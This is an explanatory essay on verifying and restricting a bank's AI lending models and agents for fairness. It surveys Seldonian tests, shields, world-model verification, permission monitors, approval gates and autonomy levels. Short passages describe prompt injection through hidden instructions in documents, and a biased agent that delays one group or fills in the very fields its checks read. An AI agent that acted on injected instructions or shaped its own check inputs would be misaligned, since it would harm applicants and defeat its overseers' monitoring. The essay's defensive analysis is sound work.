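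The average also doesn't show who is harmed by the extra errors. In the income test, the new network misclassified 98 people whom other methods classified correctly, and all 98 were high earners. A scoring network with the same tendency would refuse more people who would have repaid.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the method's name implies. The main theorem shows only that an updated network is expected to be fair, because the effects cancel on average. For steps of a finite size, even this holds only approximately. Larger samples reduce the remainder but don't remove it, and even a tiny weight on the attribute can give two groups different cut-offs. *Correct-By-Construction* reports verifier results only for the starting networks, so a bank that used this method should still run a verifier on the finished network.

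Deleting the attribute's field from the input is a simpler way to get the same property, and it gives the guarantee with certainty. If changing the attribute never changes a decision, the decisions depend only on the other fields, so a network without that field could make exactly the same ones. *Correct-By-Construction* doesn't compare its method with this alternative, and neither approach deals with proxies for the attribute.

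### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas and colleagues developed a method that can also certify group definitions of fairness. The user chooses a measure g, which is above zero when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and an acceptable probability of failure δ. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm is *Seldonian* when

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Seldonian algorithms are named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. A typical one divides the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that is accurate and likely to pass, and the second to calculate an upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

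Suppose the bank will accept a network only if the refusal rate for reliable borrowers is at most five percentage points higher in group 1 than in group 0. On the second part of the data, a candidate network refuses 12% of reliable borrowers in group 1 and 10% in group 0. With 500 reliable borrowers in each group, the 95% upper bound on the gap is about 5.3 points, above the limit, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 1,000 in each group, the bound is about 4.3 points, and the network passes.

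These bounds assume that averages are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this. The strict version can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded values, but it would need about 3,300 reliable borrowers in each group to pass this network, compared with about 600 for the approximate version. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, acknowledges that strict algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical.

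On the student records, the new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. Thomas and colleagues also tested five definitions of group fairness, one at a time, while predicting which students would have a grade average above 3.0. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, without a significant loss of accuracy, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

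The 95% guarantee covers the whole procedure, including runs that return nothing, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the released networks are fair. If every candidate the bank trains is unfair, up to 5% may still pass, so every network it releases is unfair. A bank that keeps collecting new data and trying again after each failure will probably release an unfair network eventually.

"No solution found" also doesn't show what went wrong. The bank may have too little data, or it may have required two fairness definitions that no useful network can meet together. The method limits only behaviour that somebody has defined, so, as Thomas and colleagues say, it doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

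*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. One learned model scores how helpful each answer is, and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness while limiting the average harm score, and the trained model must then pass a test on separate prompts before release. In 30 trials with the smallest language model, no released version exceeded the limit. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show how well the test stops an unsafe model.

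A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −10 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −4, which passes a limit of zero. Zero also may not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, because the cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to both costs leaves the comparison unchanged. An earlier method included extra terms in the training objective that raised the costs of harmful answers and lowered those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. The guarantee also assumes that people will use the model with the same kinds of prompts as in training.

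### Training a language model to ignore a person's group

The adviser needs training aimed specifically at unequal treatment. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled 1,737 of these as pairs that should get equivalent answers, such as requests for cooking instructions. They then used these pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model grades the answers.

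The reward model's own bias makes it misleading to compare a score for a woman's prompt with a score for a man's. The most successful of the four methods in the paper therefore grades both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the matching prompt about a man, with answers y and y′. A program τ swaps gendered words such as "she" and "he", and r is the reward model's score. Training adds a penalty based on

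½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over many answers. The first half is large if answers written for the woman score differently, as replies to her, from answers written for the man with the gendered words changed. The second half makes the same comparison for the man.

Before reinforcement learning, the model treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful and more biased. The four new methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it.

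The results also depended on the type of test. One of the methods, which makes the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests. In free text, though, the resulting model gave a White person and a Black person different advice about long-term savings. Only the White person's answer mentioned employer matching contributions, while the Black person's answer recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches. A bank that tested only its adviser's final recommendations could miss such differences in the surrounding advice.

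The method provides evidence but no proof. Two sets of answers can have the same average score even if one contains only mediocre answers and the other is half excellent and half poor. The word-swapping program doesn't change names, so some clues to a person's group remain. The results for free text rely on three language models as judges. On pairs that should get equivalent answers, the judges' agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers average over many answers to reduce this noise, but that can't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

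Performance drops somewhat on questions where people's circumstances differ. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture of prompts, the most successful method preserved the judges' ratings of answers that should depend on the person's group. But the model gave fewer correct answers than one with ordinary training on a benchmark of questions that require different treatment.

### Locked and adaptive systems

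A certificate that depends on exact weights lapses when they change. Suppose the bank corrects the hand-worked network by setting the weight on the group field to zero, so everyone needs an income of 0.75. If the next night's training moves that weight to 0.001, group 1 needs only 0.7495, and applicants with incomes between the two cut-offs get different decisions depending on their group. Guarantees that come from the model's structure last longer. Retraining doesn't add a race field to a network that lacks one, and a network without negative weights stays monotone as long as training keeps every weight at or above zero.

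Freezing the weights doesn't preserve every certificate. A proof that the group field never affects the decision holds whoever applies, but equal opportunity depends on the applicants. So a frozen network may stop meeting it when a large employer closes and the kinds of people who default change.

Medical regulators face both problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first typically authorised only *locked* algorithms, which don't change with use. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers of *adaptive* algorithms describe future changes in advance. In response, Boris Babic and colleagues argued that year in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that much of the benefit of machine learning comes from continued adaptation, and that regulators should focus less on advance plans and more on continuous monitoring. In their view, what matters is whether the system stays reliable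 on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

The FDA kept the advance plans. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve them, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices. Each plan, called a *predetermined change control plan*, describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a review.

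Such a plan can stop a biased update before it reaches anyone, but it can't help when the patients change while the algorithm stays the same. Continuous monitoring can detect that, but only after the algorithm has made some decisions about the new patients.

The bank could write a similar plan for its scoring network that combines all four restrictions. The plan would allow monthly retraining on recent loans, with the same inputs, no race or sex field and a fixed operating domain. Each new version would replace the old one only after passing a verifier's check for monotonicity and a Seldonian test of equal opportunity on fresh data. The bank would need to record applicants' race and sex for the test, even though the network never receives them.

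The monthly fairness tests would need the Bonferroni correction, unlike the monotonicity proof. With twelve tests a year, the correction cuts the permitted chance of error from 5% to about 0.4% per test, so each test needs more data.

### What carries over to a language model

Freezing carries over most easily to the bank's adviser. The bank can insist on a fixed version, if necessary in its contract with the model's supplier. But the adviser's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, any memory of earlier conversations, and the documents it consults. The bank has to freeze these too, or vary them in its tests as they will vary in use.

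Restricting the adviser to an operating domain is still useful, but it no longer leads to a proof. The bank can limit it to recommendations on mortgages for salaried applicants, which defines a population to sample from. But the program that enforces this limit has to interpret text, so it will make mistakes that a range check on numbers would not. For a general assistant, a sampling certificate can cover only the uses that somebody has tested.

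A Seldonian test can work for a language model if g is the rate of unequal treatment minus the highest rate the bank will accept. The test is then the sampling bound described earlier, plus a rule that blocks release if the model fails. The result still depends on the judge and on how closely the test prompts resemble real ones. Training for counterfactual invariance may help a model pass such a test, but can't replace it.

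The restrictions on the model itself are the hardest to apply to an adviser that reads letters. Deleting every clue to an applicant's race from a letter would remove much of its content, and the quality of a letter isn't a quantity, so the adviser couldn't be monotone in it. The bank can instead have a language model read the letter and fill in a short form, with fields such as the number of missed payments and whether illness explains them. A small monotone network with no race field would then decide from the form alone.

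The proof about the small network would hold whatever the language model wrote on the form. The language model could still introduce bias when it fills in the form, for example by accepting illness as an explanation more readily from some applicants than from others. But the bank could test this step without a judge, because a program can compare the forms for a counterfactual pair field by field. The bank would lose any information in the letter that the form has no field for. For example, if an applicant missed two payments because a flood closed her workplace, either a loan officer would have to consider her explanation or the form would need more fields.

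## Restricting what the system may do without approval

The bank's agent makes decisions and writes to applicants itself, so the bank may want to restrict what it can do alone. Suppose the agent may approve loans but must refer anyone it would refuse to a loan officer. A biased agent can then no longer refuse anyone, but it can still treat one group worse while taking only permitted steps. For example, it might refer 30% of reliable Black applicants and 15% of equally reliable White applicants, so that the Black applicants have to wait for an officer twice as often.

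Restricting what a biased system may do limits the harm it can cause, but doesn't show that the system is unbiased. If officers decide within ten days and judge each case for themselves, the agent's bias can delay an applicant's loan by up to ten days but can't cause the bank to refuse it. The bank can promise this without inspecting the agent's language model.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a learned agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead it to break a stated rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from rules written in *temporal logic*, a notation for requirements about the order of events.

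A shield has to account for what can happen after the next action. Suppose the agent must never send a decision without an officer's signature, every applicant must get a decision within ten days, and officers take up to two days to sign. If the agent hasn't passed a file to an officer by day 9, it has broken neither rule, but it may no longer be able to keep both. Working backwards from the deadline shows that the shield must force the agent to pass on the file by day 8. In general, a situation is safe if some available action leads only to other safe situations, whatever the rest of the world does. The shield blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe situation.

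The shield depends on the rules, a simplified model of the environment, and the agent's observed behaviour, but not on how the agent learns. Its guarantee therefore still holds after the agent is retrained, as the two-run filter's does. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the model of the environment. If an officer takes three days to sign and the model doesn't allow for that, the proof no longer applies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates building the model for small grid worlds, in which an agent must, for example, cross slippery ground without sliding into lava. One command turns the simulated world into a model, and the software computes the shield once, before training. This works because the grid world is itself a program with known rules,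 and nobody has such a program for mortgage applicants.

### Checking plans against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a broader version of the same idea. A *guaranteed safe* system has a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

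Suppose the agent plans to ask every applicant for two more documents. The bank's specification allows the resulting dropout rates of the two groups to differ by at most two percentage points. If the world model predicts that 5% of one group and 6% of the other will drop out, the verifier accepts the plan. But if 12% of the second group actually drop out, perhaps because more of them are self-employed and have no payslips, the guarantee holds for the model's predictions but not for the real applicants.

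Under the proposal, the model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The bank could assume only that between 3% and 15% of each group will drop out. The true figures fall within this range, but the verifier must allow for a gap of up to 12 percentage points between groups, so it rejects the plan and would do so even if the groups dropped out at the same rate.

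In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) supports the aim but criticises the assumptions behind existing methods. Methods that verify agents as they learn either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't scale to large problems. He argues that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings, where people most need guarantees.

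Delgrange's remedy is for agents to learn their world models and keep measuring how far to trust them. For example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor may find a shortcut that its model wrongly predicts is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, not a working system. As of 2026, the approach is therefore much closer to being usable for a narrow task with known rules than for an agent that deals with applicants, employers and other banks.

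### Permissions and data-flow rules

The bank doesn't need to model its applicants to control which tools its agent uses, but a list of permitted tools is a crude restriction. An agent allowed to send email could still send a bank statement to the wrong person. An attacker could also cause this by *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore adds rules about data. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it treats the language model as a black box, labels data by origin, and checks each use of a tool against those labels and the context. The agent's plan is a program written in a restricted version of Python. Some features of this version still make it hard to prove in advance where data will go, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit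 conditions.

A bank could use the same mechanism against bias by labelling any detail that reveals an applicant's race and blocking data with that label from reaching the decision tool. This goes further than deleting the race field, because the label stays with the detail when the agent copies it into a summary. But a program must first recognise such details, and it will miss some.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how to allow for such mistakes. In one example, an agent runs a tool that removes sensitive data from a file, merges the result with a second file, and sends everything to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

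0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool may fail only on sensitive files, and only when the second file is harmless. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor with a 30% limit would block the email under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the assumption of independence. That assumption can be badly wrong, because a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again on a second pass.

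The exact worst-case risk takes too long to compute for complicated tasks, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never understates it. On two collections of agent runs, the approximation blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. The average check took about 0.2 seconds on one collection and 0.3 on the other.

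"Utility" in this experiment means the share of blocks that were correct, not the share of tasks completed, so these figures don't show how much work the agents could still do. The researchers also generated the probabilities at random and left out the more complex runs, so the results mainly show that the approximation agrees with the exact calculation.

Long tasks are a particular problem because small risks can add up. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, then in the worst case the result is certain to be sensitive. The monitor would then block the agent, even though the risk from each file was low.

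### Which rules a program can check

All these mechanisms need rules that a program can apply. A program can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but deciding whether the conflict was important enough to disclose takes judgment. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to sort 832 conditions into these two types. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

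The most relevant result for the bank concerns 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent. All four models tended to classify conditions that needed judgment as ones a program could check. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the conditions that needed judgment, compared with 1% in the regulatory texts. One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. A program can read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm what the agent had recorded.

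Rhodes's method writes a check for each condition and then tests it. It accepts the check only if the agent can't write the fields the check reads, the result responds to changes in those fields, and rewording the record doesn't change the result. The method accepted 20 of the 73 conditions, 3 of them wrongly, so it would replace 27.4% of the calls to a judge. Accepting every condition that all four models classified as checkable would replace 56.2%, with 7 mistakes. The sample is small and comes from one agent, but it suggests that fixed checks may cover only a minority of a credit agent's rules.

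The restriction on fields applies to fairness checks too. The bank should count refusals and delays from its email server and loan register, not from the agent's notes.

### Tasks completed with and without a gate

What is lost by stopping an agent depends on what it would otherwise have done. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that, before each action with outside consequences, examines the remembered facts behind it and decides whether the agent should proceed, check a fact or decline to act.

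Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank's agent has an out-of-date income in its memory, and that passing the case to an officer costs £50. If acting on a wrong income would cost £20, the expected loss is £2, so the agent should proceed. If it would cost £2,000, the expected loss is £200, so the agent should first run a £10 check that is right 90% of the time. This brings the expected total cost to £39, less than the cost of an officer. If a mistake would cost £10,000, the agent should go straight to the officer, because the expected loss from proceeding would be about £122 even after a check that finds no error.

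Wang and colleagues tested the gate in two simulated environments. The table compares it with an agent that always proceeds.

| | ToolSandbox, no gate | ToolSandbox, gate | AppWorld, no gate | AppWorld, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the agent acted | 100% | 44.2% | 100% | 57.4% |
| Cases in which a harmful action passed | 66.7% | 0% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| Harm, including the agent's planning errors | 68.8% | 7.0% | 19.5% | 10.0% |
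| Tasks completed | 68.2% | 73.9% | 35.5% | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, the agent completed more tasks with the gate, probably because many of its unchecked actions relied on outdated facts. In AppWorld, where unchecked actions did harm less often, it completed 56 of 200 runs with the gate and 71 without it. The AppWorld gate was a simplified version, which may explain part of the drop.

The gate doesn't check for bias, so it can confirm that two applicants' incomes are correct and then let the agent treat them differently. Like the limits of an operating domain, it may also delay one group more than another, for example if the bank's records for that group are more often out of date.

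### Enforcing fairness through running totals

The bank can enforce only some definitions of "does not discriminate" one action at a time. The two-run filter already prevents decisions from depending directly on the group field, because it can test each decision separately. Demographic parity concerns refusal rates, so it can't be tested on a single decision, and a program that enforces it has to remember earlier ones.

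*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that counts how many members of each group have applied and how many the system has accepted. For each new applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the system's recommendation and the penalty assigned to changing that recommendation. It then makes the final decision, so that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is within a limit after a fixed number of decisions.

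The algorithm that designs the shield works backwards from the last decision. It assigns a penalty of zero to final totals that meet the limit and an infinite penalty to those that don't. For each earlier set of totals and each possible recommendation, it chooses to follow or reverse the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected penalty. The algorithm tracks only the totals, not the order of the decisions, so computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

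Suppose the limit is ten percentage points, and after 99 applications the bank has approved 29 of 49 people in group 1 and 35 of 50 in group 2. The last applicant belongs to group 1, and the system recommends refusing her. Refusing her would leave approval rates of 58% and 70%, so the shield approves her instead, which reduces the gap to ten points. If she had belonged to group 2, refusing her would have left a gap of 9.4 points, and the shield would have allowed it. Like separate thresholds for each group, the shield makes her decision depend on her group, so it fails a counterfactual test.

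In tests on four standard datasets, unshielded systems exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while shielded systems never exceeded it. The loss of accuracy was often small, but it exceeded 50% for equal opportunity on the German credit data.

To enforce equal opportunity, the shield also needs each applicant's true outcome soon after the decision. A mortgage lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

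Decisions can be fair in each period but unfair overall. Suppose 90 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2 apply in January, and the bank approves 80% of each group. In February, 10 people from group 1 and 90 from group 2 apply, and the bank approves 20% of each. The gap in approval rates is zero in both months, but over the two months the bank approves 74 of 100 people in group 1 and 26 of 100 in group 2. Cano and colleagues also tested a shield that recalculates its plan each period from the full history. It met the limit in every test run, although its guarantee no longer holds when too few members of a group apply.

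A shield of this kind may do nothing for a long time and then abruptly overrule the system. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler version that intervenes at random, with a probability that rises with the gap. Its main example is a program that chooses between two companies' advertisements. If the companies bid equally and the program picks each with probability one half, the program is fair, but there is about a 26% chance that one company will have less than 40% of the space after 20 choices.

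One of their shields reverses a choice that favours the company already ahead with probability 4(μ − 0.5)², where μ is one company's share so far. This is 4% when the leading company has 60% of the space and 16% when it has 70%. The shield has to keep correcting a biased underlying program. Bringing a 65% share down to 50% means reversing about 15% of all choices in the long run.

The guarantee is probabilistic and can take a long time to become useful. For a target of 50% and a tolerance of ten points either way, the general formula limits the chance of being outside the range after t choices to

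2e^(−t/3200)

This falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions, though the researchers' exact calculations can support stronger claims earlier. When the shield compares acceptance rates between two groups and the smaller group makes up a fifth of applicants, the formula requires about five times as many decisions. If the underlying system changes, for example through retraining, the shield can no longer guarantee that the average settles at the target, but a strong enough shield can still keep it within a range.

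A running total covers only what the bank counts, so the bank would also have to track document requests, withdrawals and waiting times to catch an agent that drives some applicants away before a decision. If the totals showed a gap, the bank could investigate it instead of reversing decisions to close it.

### When a person has to approve

Many of these mechanisms can refer difficult cases to a person. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider doing this for tasks too complex for their monitor, but warn that it could cause *approval fatigue*, in which people receive so many requests that they stop examining them. Frequent requests also defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

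Attentive reviewers may still follow biased advice. In hiring experiments that Wilson and colleagues published in 2025, people who received recommendations from a biased AI system tended to favour the same group of candidates as the system. Suppose the agent's recommendations create a ten-point gap between two groups. If an unbiased loan officer judges 20% of the files independently and follows the agent on the rest, an eight-point gap remains.

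An officer who reads one file at a time would also have trouble noticing a difference between groups. If the agent wrongly refuses 12% of reliable borrowers in one group and 10% in the other, a standard statistical test needs about 3,800 reliable borrowers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An officer might not see that many in a career, and wouldn't know at the time which of them were reliable.

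Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often can't do the checking that policies on human oversight of government algorithms assign to them. The promise of oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. His argument implies that the bank shouldn't count its officers' approval as a safeguard until it has shown that they catch biased recommendations.

The bank could measure how often officers catch bias by planting biased recommendations among the real ones. If officers correct 20 of 50, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. The planted cases have to look like ordinary ones, and the bank must correct any that the officers miss before a letter goes out.

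Review is more likely to help if the officer records a decision before seeing the agent's, has time to read the file, and can obtain information that the agent lacked. The bank can make time by requiring the officer's approval only for decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as refusals. But if officers see only the refusals, they can't correct the agent's unjustified approvals, which could also favour one group.

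For systems that advise human experts, Cano and colleagues suggest using a fairness shield to correct the AI's recommendations before the expert sees them. The expert could still reintroduce a gap by accepting recommendations for one group more often than for the other. The bank would therefore need to base its running totals on the officers' final decisions and give those totals to someone with the authority to suspend the agent.

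## Weighing verifiability against lost usefulness

A restriction that makes the bank's system easier to verify usually makes it less useful, because loan officers have to decide more cases or applicants have to wait longer. The bank can compare the two effects with a little algebra. Let V be the average value of a decision by the unrestricted system, and r the share of that value that remains under the restriction. Let p₁ be the rate of biased decisions without the restriction, p₂ the rate with it, and h the harm from one biased decision. On average, a decision is worth V − p₁h without the restriction and rV − p₂h with it, so the bank should restrict the system when

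(p₁ − p₂)h > (1 − r)V

The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents per decision, and the right side is the value it loses.

Suppose a decision is worth $10, the restriction keeps 92% of that value, and a proof shows that it removes the bias completely, so p₂ is zero. The restriction costs 80 cents per decision, which is worthwhile if h is more than $0.80/p₁. The bank can estimate p₁ by testing the unrestricted system.

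| Clean samples | Estimate of p₁ | Restriction pays if a biased decision does more harm than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% (95% upper bound) | $14 |
| 50 | 1/52, or 1.9% (average) | $42 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (95% upper bound) | $8,000 |
| 30,000 | 1/30,002, or 0.003% (average) | $24,000 |

The upper bounds are one-sided bounds for a clean run. The averages assume that, before any testing, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean samples, the average rate, weighted by how well each rate fits the results, is 1/(n + 2).

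An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, paying 6.1% interest instead of 6% costs about $7,000 more over the full term. If h is $7,000, the restriction is clearly worthwhile after 50 clean samples. After 30,000 clean samples, the bank should narrowly prefer the unrestricted system, even if the bank uses the upper bound.

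The bank can also use the rule to work out how many clean samples would justify dropping the restriction:

n ≈ 3h / ((1 − r)V)

For a harm of $7,000, this is about 26,000 tests. If each test costs $5, the check costs about $130,000. A lender that makes a million decisions a year would recover this in two months, but one that makes 10,000 a year would need 16 years. A small bank may therefore be right to keep a restriction that a large bank can afford to replace with testing.

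### Worst case or average?

After the same 50 clean samples, a harm of $30 justifies the restriction under the upper bound but not under the average. The average suits a bank that wants the best result over many decisions, but it depends on what the bank assumed before testing. Few people would think a bias rate of 90% as likely as one of 1%. Suppose the bank's experience with similar systems suggests a rate of about 1%, and it gives that experience as much weight as 100 samples. After 50 clean samples, its estimate falls to 1/150, and the restriction is justified only if the harm exceeds $120. After 30,000 clean samples, the harm would have to exceed about $24,000 with either starting assumption.

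The upper bound needs no such assumption, but it counts a lack of testing against the system. With no tests, the bound is 100%, so any harm above 80 cents would justify the restriction. This is reasonable for a new system whose mistakes the bank couldn't correct, but too cautious for one the bank can try on a few hundred applications while officers make the real decisions.

Both estimates depend on how well the tests detect bias. If the judge misses half of the biased outputs, the true upper bound after 50 clean samples is twice as high, and the break-even harm falls from $14 to about $7. A proof that the group field never changes a decision also makes p₂ zero only for that bias, since the system could still use a postcode as a proxy for race.

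### Who gains and who is harmed

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The bank gets most of V, while applicants bear most of h. Suppose a biased refusal costs the bank $5 in lost profit and occasional legal claims. A bank that counted only its own losses would leave the system unrestricted after 50 clean samples, because $5 is less than $14, even if each biased refusal cost the applicant $7,000.

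Public agencies can make the same mistake. *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites MiDAS, a system Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS was wrong in 85% of its fraud determinations, but a state that counted only the money it recovered could have considered it a success. The 85% figure measures errors in general, not bias against a group.

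Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who benefits from a system and who is harmed by its errors. They point out that a system can cut an institution's costs by leaving applicants to deal with delays, paperwork and appeals, and they would count these burdens as part of the system's performance. For the bank, this means including applicants' losses in h. The bank should also count their gains in V, since applicants benefit from quick, accurate decisions and a restriction may take away that benefit.

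Even when the total includes every harm, most of the harm can fall on one group. Suppose 1% of all decisions are biased, each biased decision does $50 of harm, and all of them affect a minority that makes up 10% of applicants. The average harm is 50 cents per decision, less than the 80 cents the restriction costs. But within the minority, one decision in ten is biased and the average harm is $5. The bank should therefore apply the rule to each group separately as well as to everyone together.

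### Rights

Some people will object to putting any price on discrimination. The rule lets a firm justify more bias by making more money. If each decision were worth $1,000 instead of $10, the same restriction would cost $80 per decision, and a bank with a 1% bias rate would accept any harm up to $8,000. A refused applicant could reasonably answer that the bank's profits have nothing to do with her right to equal treatment.

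The bank can address this objection by setting a limit first and using the rule only to choose among systems within that limit. When choosing the scoring network, it could require a proof that the group field never changes a decision, then pick the most useful candidate that has such a proof.

No such proof is available for the adviser, so a strict right would rule it out. To use the adviser, the bank would have to accept a tested limit, such as one biased decision in 10,000. Accepting a limit also implies a price for each biased decision. If the bank would pay 80 cents per decision to remove a bias rate just above 1 in 10,000 but not one just below it, it is valuing a biased decision at about $8,000. Defenders of rights can reply that the limit reflects only how much testing is practical, not what the injury is worth. That is a fair reply as long as the bank tightens the limit when testing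 gets cheaper.

### One model in many banks

The rule treats each decision separately, but many lenders may buy the same model. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 5% of reliable borrowers in some group. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is about one in three million. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in 20. Being refused by one bank is an inconvenience, but being refused by every bank can mean not buying a house, so h grows with the number of banks that rely on the model. (Separate systems would fall somewhere between these extremes, because lenders often use the same credit records.)

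A shared model also strengthens the case for using the upper bound. If 100 banks use unrelated systems, a regulator can expect some estimates of bias to be too high and others too low, whereas if they all use one model, a single underestimate applies to them all. But the banks can also share the cost of testing, provided the tests resemble the applications each bank receives. A supplier with hundreds of customers may easily afford a check of 30,000 samples that no small bank could.

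### The people who would decide instead

Restricting the agent usually means giving some decisions to people, who may be biased too. Suppose 20% of applications go to loan officers, who make biased decisions on 5% of them. Even if the automated decisions are free of bias, p₂ is 1%. With the average estimate of 1.9% for the unrestricted system, the break-even harm rises from $42 to about $87. If officers make biased decisions on 10% of the referred applications, p₂ is 2%, so the restriction slightly increases bias as well as costing money.

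The bank should use the same standard for the adviser and the officers. If it uses an upper bound on the adviser's bias but an average for the officers' bias, it will restrict the adviser too often. It can measure the officers' bias with paired files, as it does for the adviser, although people read slowly and may notice that they have seen a similar file before.

Even strong opponents of autonomous agents accept part of this point. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent but don't affect software. They add that language models are inconsistent for other reasons and repeat biases in the human text they learned from. They also warn that consistency can conflict with fairness, since treating everyone identically disadvantages people who need more help.

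### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI systems, which they define as systems that can write and run code beyond limits that people have set. They compared five levels of autonomy against 14 values, including accuracy, equity, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error.

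Their argument is stronger on safety than on bias. They attribute unfairness largely to the underlying model and say it is present at every level of autonomy. Giving the bank's agent less autonomy would therefore do little to reduce how often its model favours one group, though it might reduce the harm from each biased recommendation.

They find no clear benefit from full autonomy, but they don't measure how much usefulness people would give up by forgoing it. They acknowledge that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy increases. They also report that supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change. The bank doesn't have to settle that dispute, because an agent that can only use a fixed set of tools falls below their top level of autonomy, and they think such semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance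 of risks and benefits.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes choosing an agent's level of autonomy to suit the task, and names each level after the user's role. An *operator* directs the agent's work and a *collaborator* shares it. A *consultant* gives the agent advice and preferences, an *approver* signs off on consequential actions, and an *observer* can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. The paper recommends the operator level for work where mistakes have serious consequences and accountability matters, and the approver level for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. It suggests that the observer level could suit closed environments, or tasks where a person's involvement would make the results worse.

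This approach fits the rule well because the bank can compare several levels instead of choosing between restriction and freedom. The table uses invented figures for three of these levels, and its last three columns give the net value of a decision for different amounts of harm.

| Loan officer's role | Value per decision | Biased decisions | h = $20 | h = $100 | h = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
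| Observer | $10.00 | 2% | $9.60 | $8.00 | −$30.00 |
| Approver | $9.20 | 0.5% | $9.10 | $8.70 | −$0.80 |
| Operator | $6.00 | 0.2% | $5.96 | $5.80 | $2.00 |

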